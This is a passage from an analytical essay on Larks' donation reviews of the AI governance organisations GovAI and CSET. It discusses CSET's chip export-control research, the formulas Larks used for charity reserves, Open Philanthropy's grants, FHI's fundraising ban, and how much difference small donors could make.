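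Sempere concluded that CSET's output was about what a competent think tank would produce, and then relied on Open Philanthropy's willingness to keep funding it. This limits what the evaluation adds, because a reader who follows Larks' link for a second opinion will largely be relying on the funder's.

### Papers as a measure of a think tank

A review of papers misses much of CSET's purpose, but Larks replied that nobody can assign the credit for outreach. There is some support for this in the fact that Sempere looked directly at CSET's policy work and still could not say what it had achieved.

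But the same problem affects papers. Larks could check whether an argument was sound, but could not show that any paper had made AI safer. The reply is also weaker for advice to governments than for public campaigns, because advice to governments leaves more evidence. CSET reported, for example, that Congress had asked for its advice on intelligence and defence bills that became law, and that the CHIPS for America Act, which supports American chip manufacturing, included some of its recommendations. An evaluator could compare those recommendations with the text of the law. A match would not prove that CSET was responsible for the provisions, since other people wanted them too, but it would be better evidence than an impression that CSET was well connected.

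### Semiconductors and export controls

The largest omission from Larks' reviews is CSET's work on semiconductors, the chips that run AI systems. CSET published more than ten analyses of how companies make and supply these chips, and none is among the sixteen papers Larks covered. CSET found that China still depended on the United States and its allies for the machines that make advanced chips, especially the photolithography machines that print circuits onto silicon. It argued that export controls on these machines would work only if countries such as Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan joined in.

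In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips. CSET's experts had briefed the Bureau, and two of the testimonies that Sempere summarised had supported controls on chip-making equipment. Saif Khan, who wrote several of CSET's chip reports, had gone on secondment to the National Security Council by the time CSET published its three-year record. Larks summarised Fedasiuk's *Harnessed Lightning* in one line as a paper on the Chinese military's use of AI. Fedasiuk had told *The Washington Post* that there were "large gaps" in American export controls.

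This shows that CSET made the case early and had access to the people who wrote the rules, but they might have acted the same way without it. They also did not follow its advice in full, since the United States acted alone at first, and Japan and the Netherlands agreed to similar controls only in 2023.

Even with proof that CSET had influenced the export controls, a donor would still need to decide whether the controls were good for AI safety. Sempere thought CSET's research on chips and immigration was positive, but noted that it treated the United States as being in a race with China. Export controls might slow China and give the United States more time to be careful, but they might also make it harder for the two countries to agree on limits later. Larks objected that GovAI's paper on policy levers was mostly about the race with China, and would probably have said the same of CSET's chip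 reports.

CSET still works on these subjects. In February 2026 it released *China's Military AI Wish List*, in which Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul examined thousands of requests for proposals, published by the Chinese military in 2023 and 2024, to find out which AI technologies it wanted to buy. CSET published its annual report for 2025 the following month.

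## Did individual donors have reason to give to GovAI or CSET?

Larks did not choose GovAI or CSET for a donation in any of the four reviews. The main stated reason was that both groups seemed to have enough money. That was probably right given what a donor could know at the time, but the evidence for it varied a lot from year to year.

### How much money is enough?

In 2018 Larks estimated how many years an organisation's reserves would last with this formula:

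reserves = (cash and grants) / (next year's budget − committed annual funding)

Suppose an organisation holds $3 million and plans to spend $2 million next year, and a funder has promised $1 million a year towards that. Before 2019, Larks divided the reserves by only the $1 million the organisation still had to raise, which gives three years. From 2019, Larks divided by the whole budget, which gives a year and a half. The newer method is probably safer, because the older one can count the same promise twice, once among the grants and once as committed funding. Larks called the results "suggestive only".

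Larks thought donors should want charities to hold smaller reserves than the charities themselves would like. Charities like large reserves because a charity is expensive to set up and close down, and a bad year for donations could force a good one to close. But Larks thought that money in the bank could be doing good now, and that future donors could pay for future work. Larks also saw a greater risk of a charity "going rogue" if it had large savings, because it would have less need to convince anyone that it was useful. In 2018 Larks thought a year's reserves gave a charity plenty of time to raise more. By 2020 Larks had raised the limit on reserves to about 18 months.

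Larks also considered what would happen if charities and donors disagreed about how much to hold in reserve. A charity that wanted two years of reserves but could raise only one might cut its spending to make the money last. Donors would then decide that it needed even less, and the cycle would repeat until it had no budget. Larks was content with this outcome because the money would go to groups that turn it into research sooner. That is fine if the cautious charities are also the less useful ones, but Larks gave no reason to think they are.

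In 2021, GovAI told Larks it had about $3.5 million in cash, which it expected to last two to three years. This implies spending of $1.2 million (3.5 / 3) to $1.75 million (3.5 / 2) a year, so GovAI was already past both of Larks' limits. It would have had to spend about $2.3 million a year to bring its reserves down to 18 months. That was possible, because GovAI had just left a university partly to have more room for new activities, and it warned that faster growth would make the money run out sooner. But a donor could reasonably have waited a year to see whether it grew.

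### The advice on FHI and GovAI

GovAI was part of FHI until 2021, so Larks' advice on FHI in the 2018 to 2020 reviews also applied to GovAI. In 2018 Larks reported that Open Philanthropy had awarded FHI $13.4 million over three years, largely for AI safety. Larks thought Open Philanthropy's explanation of the grant was too brief to be much help to other donors.

FHI did not reply to Larks' emails about donations in 2018, 2019 or 2020. Each year Larks wrote that FHI seemed to be limited more by talent than by money, and in 2018 added that this weakened the case for donating. The unanswered emails are weak evidence that FHI had enough money, since busy people also fail to reply. On 26 December 2020, Larks added a correction to the published review, saying that FHI had explained that it could not share its financial information but would still appreciate donations.

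In 2021 Larks reported that Oxford had apparently banned FHI from fundraising, and that FHI could not share its finances because of the ban. FHI apparently had enough money to last until it could resume fundraising, which it expected to do in the new year. Larks did not know why the university had imposed the ban, and warned that the lack of disclosure made it very difficult to check FHI properly. FHI closed in April 2024, and by its own account its faculty at Oxford had frozen its fundraising and hiring since 2020.

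After GovAI left FHI, donors could see its cash and runway for the first time, and could give to it without giving to the rest of FHI. But Larks wrote that GovAI was "not currently actively soliciting donations", and added only a link for anyone who wanted to give anyway.

### The advice on CSET

Larks had no figures from CSET and relied on news of its grants. In 2020 Larks noted that CSET had apparently launched with $55 million from Open Philanthropy and had since raised money from the Hewlett Foundation, another large American funder. Larks assumed that CSET did not need more, and assumed the same in 2021 after Open Philanthropy gave it another $50 million.

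The first amount matches Open Philanthropy's grant page. The second is slightly uncertain, because the same review's list of Open Philanthropy's grants puts it at $47 million. Either figure fits CSET's statement that it had over $100 million for 2019 to 2025. That is roughly $14 million a year, so the 2021 money alone would have lasted about three years. The assumption was sound, although Larks never worked out CSET's reserves.

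In 2021 Open Philanthropy gave CSET nearly as much money as it had before, although CSET had by then published many reports. Larks expected a maturing organisation's funding to shift from insiders to the wider public, which had not happened at CSET. Grants to CSET made up over two-thirds of the $68.5 million that Larks estimated Open Philanthropy had spent on AI that year.

### Three separate claims

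A donor reading these entries could easily confuse three claims: that a group's work is good, that it needs money, and that a small gift would change what it does. Larks treated these claims differently for GovAI and CSET.

| Group | The work is good | The group needs money | A small gift would change what it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| FHI, including GovAI, 2018–2020 | Asserted | Doubted, without figures | Called unlikely in 2020 |
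| GovAI, 2021 | Asserted | Left open, though its figures suggest not | Left open |
| CSET, 2019–2021 | Left open | Assumed not | Left open |

Larks gave no overall verdict on CSET's research, so the comment that "they do not need more donations" was neither praise nor criticism of it. If Open Philanthropy had stopped funding CSET, readers of Larks' reviews would have had little basis for deciding whether to donate.

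The last claim matters most to small donors, and Larks discussed it best when reviewing another organisation, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI). BERI helps university research groups, including FHI, with tasks such as hiring. In 2021 it let donors restrict a gift to one of these groups, but Larks guessed that the restriction might make no difference for small donors. If BERI planned to spend $100,000 on FHI and a donor gave $5,000 for FHI, BERI could move $5,000 of its other money elsewhere. It would still spend $100,000 on FHI, and the donor would in effect have funded something else.

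The same thing can happen with a large funder. If Open Philanthropy has decided how much CSET should have in total, a donor who gives CSET $1,000 may only reduce its next grant from Open Philanthropy by $1,000. Open Philanthropy can then spend that money on something else, so a donor who wanted more research on AI policy may end up paying for a project in a different field.

### Small donors beside a large funder

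Individual donors still have some reason to give to a group with one dominant funder. The group may hesitate to publish conclusions the funder would dislike, and it could lose most of its income if the funder changed its mind. These risks matter especially for a think tank that advises governments on AI and gets nearly all its money from a foundation with its own views on AI regulation.

Small donors can't do much for the independence of an organisation as large as CSET. Supplying a tenth of a $14 million budget would take 1,400 people giving $1,000 each every year. Another foundation like Hewlett would do far more. The argument is stronger for GovAI, where 120 to 175 such donors could have supplied a tenth of the 2021 budget. They might also have valued the work for different reasons than a foundation would.

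The risk that the funder would leave was also smaller than it looked. Open Philanthropy had once expected to reconsider its support for CSET if Jason Matheny left, but it gave CSET about $47 million in 2021, the year he did. His departure did no financial harm, so individual donors did not need to give as protection against it.

Small donors would have a good reason to give if Open Philanthropy limited its own share of a charity's funding. In the reviews from 2018 to 2020, Larks complained that it sometimes did this, paying for only 50% or 60% of what a charity needed. Under a 60% limit, each dollar from other donors allows Open Philanthropy to give another $1.50. Larks thought the policy was bad because charities had to spend money on marketing, donors had to spend time on research, and good projects could go unfunded if nobody else gave. There is no sign that Open Philanthropy applied such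 a limit to CSET, since its grants account for nearly all the funding that CSET reported.

### Where Larks gave

Larks' own choices, once decoded from rot13, were these:

- In 2018, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a technical research group at Berkeley, and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a small group that works mostly on strategy.
- In 2019, CHAI and GCRI again, Ought (which studied how to break hard questions into parts that people can check), and the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which makes grants to individuals and small projects.
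- In 2020, CHAI, the LTFF and probably BERI.
- In 2021, the LTFF, with BERI as the probable second choice.

These passages never name GovAI or CSET, but they do discuss FHI, which GovAI was then part of. In 2019 Larks wrote that FHI had consistently produced some of the best research but was "not convinced" that it had a high need for funding. In 2020 Larks listed FHI with DeepMind and OpenAI among the places where extra money was unlikely to help. Larks did note that a gift to BERI would indirectly support FHI, which is as close as GovAI came to receiving money from Larks.

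Reserves can't be the whole explanation. CHAI had about two years of reserves in each of the three years when Larks chose it, which is well over the limit and about the same as GovAI had in 2021. In 2019 Larks admitted that CHAI's savings made its need less urgent, but gave anyway because there were few chances to fund technical work on AI safety. That exception didn't cover GovAI or CSET, which worked on governance. Larks also mildly preferred groups outside the San Francisco Bay Area, believing that funders there favour their neighbours. This should have favoured GovAI in Oxford and CSET in Washington over CHAI in Berkeley, but the preference for technical work evidently mattered more. A donor who valued governance research more highly could have given to GovAI despite its reserves.

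Larks was also more forgiving of the LTFF than of FHI. The LTFF's website was about eight months out of date in 2021 and left out 55 grants worth some $3.5 million. Larks criticised this at length but donated because the fund had privately shared adequate information, a reason that is hard to reconcile with Larks' preference for public evidence. The better reason to donate was that the LTFF could reach researchers whom small donors would never find, so donors' money was more likely to pay for something new. The fund also granted only about $5 million in 2021, roughly a tenth of what CSET received from Open Philanthropy, so a donation of a given size made up a much larger share of the LTFF's budget than of CSET's.

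In 2021 Larks also asked each organisation which other organisation it would most like to see funded. The LTFF was by far the most common answer, followed by the general suggestion to fund something that seemed short of money. Larks reported no other names, so if any organisations chose GovAI or CSET, they were too few for Larks to mention.

Larks reasonably warned that the question favoured well-known organisations at the social centre of the field, and that some of the organisations asked might hope for grants from the LTFF. The first warning makes GovAI's absence slightly more significant, since GovAI was well known and well connected. But the organisations asked may have thought highly of GovAI and assumed that it had enough money.

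### Later advice and funding

Gavin's later survey of the field, *shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, was not mainly meant to direct donations, but it did suggest giving to the LTFF, the funding platform Manifund, the research training programme MATS or, for very large gifts, Lightspeed. Gavin argued that a lack of money was holding up some good work, and that donors could use specialist grantmakers for free. The omission of GovAI and CSET is little evidence about either group's merits, because the survey covered alignment research. The advice to let a specialist choose is close to what Larks had been doing with the LTFF since 2019.

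The 2021 figures are now too old to guide a donor. GovAI estimated that its cash would run out by the end of 2024 at the latest, so its work since then has depended on newer money. The $100 million that CSET reported was for the years up to 2025, so Larks' assumption that CSET had enough may no longer hold in 2026. To work out whether either group needs public donations now, a donor would need its current budget and a list of what funders have already promised.
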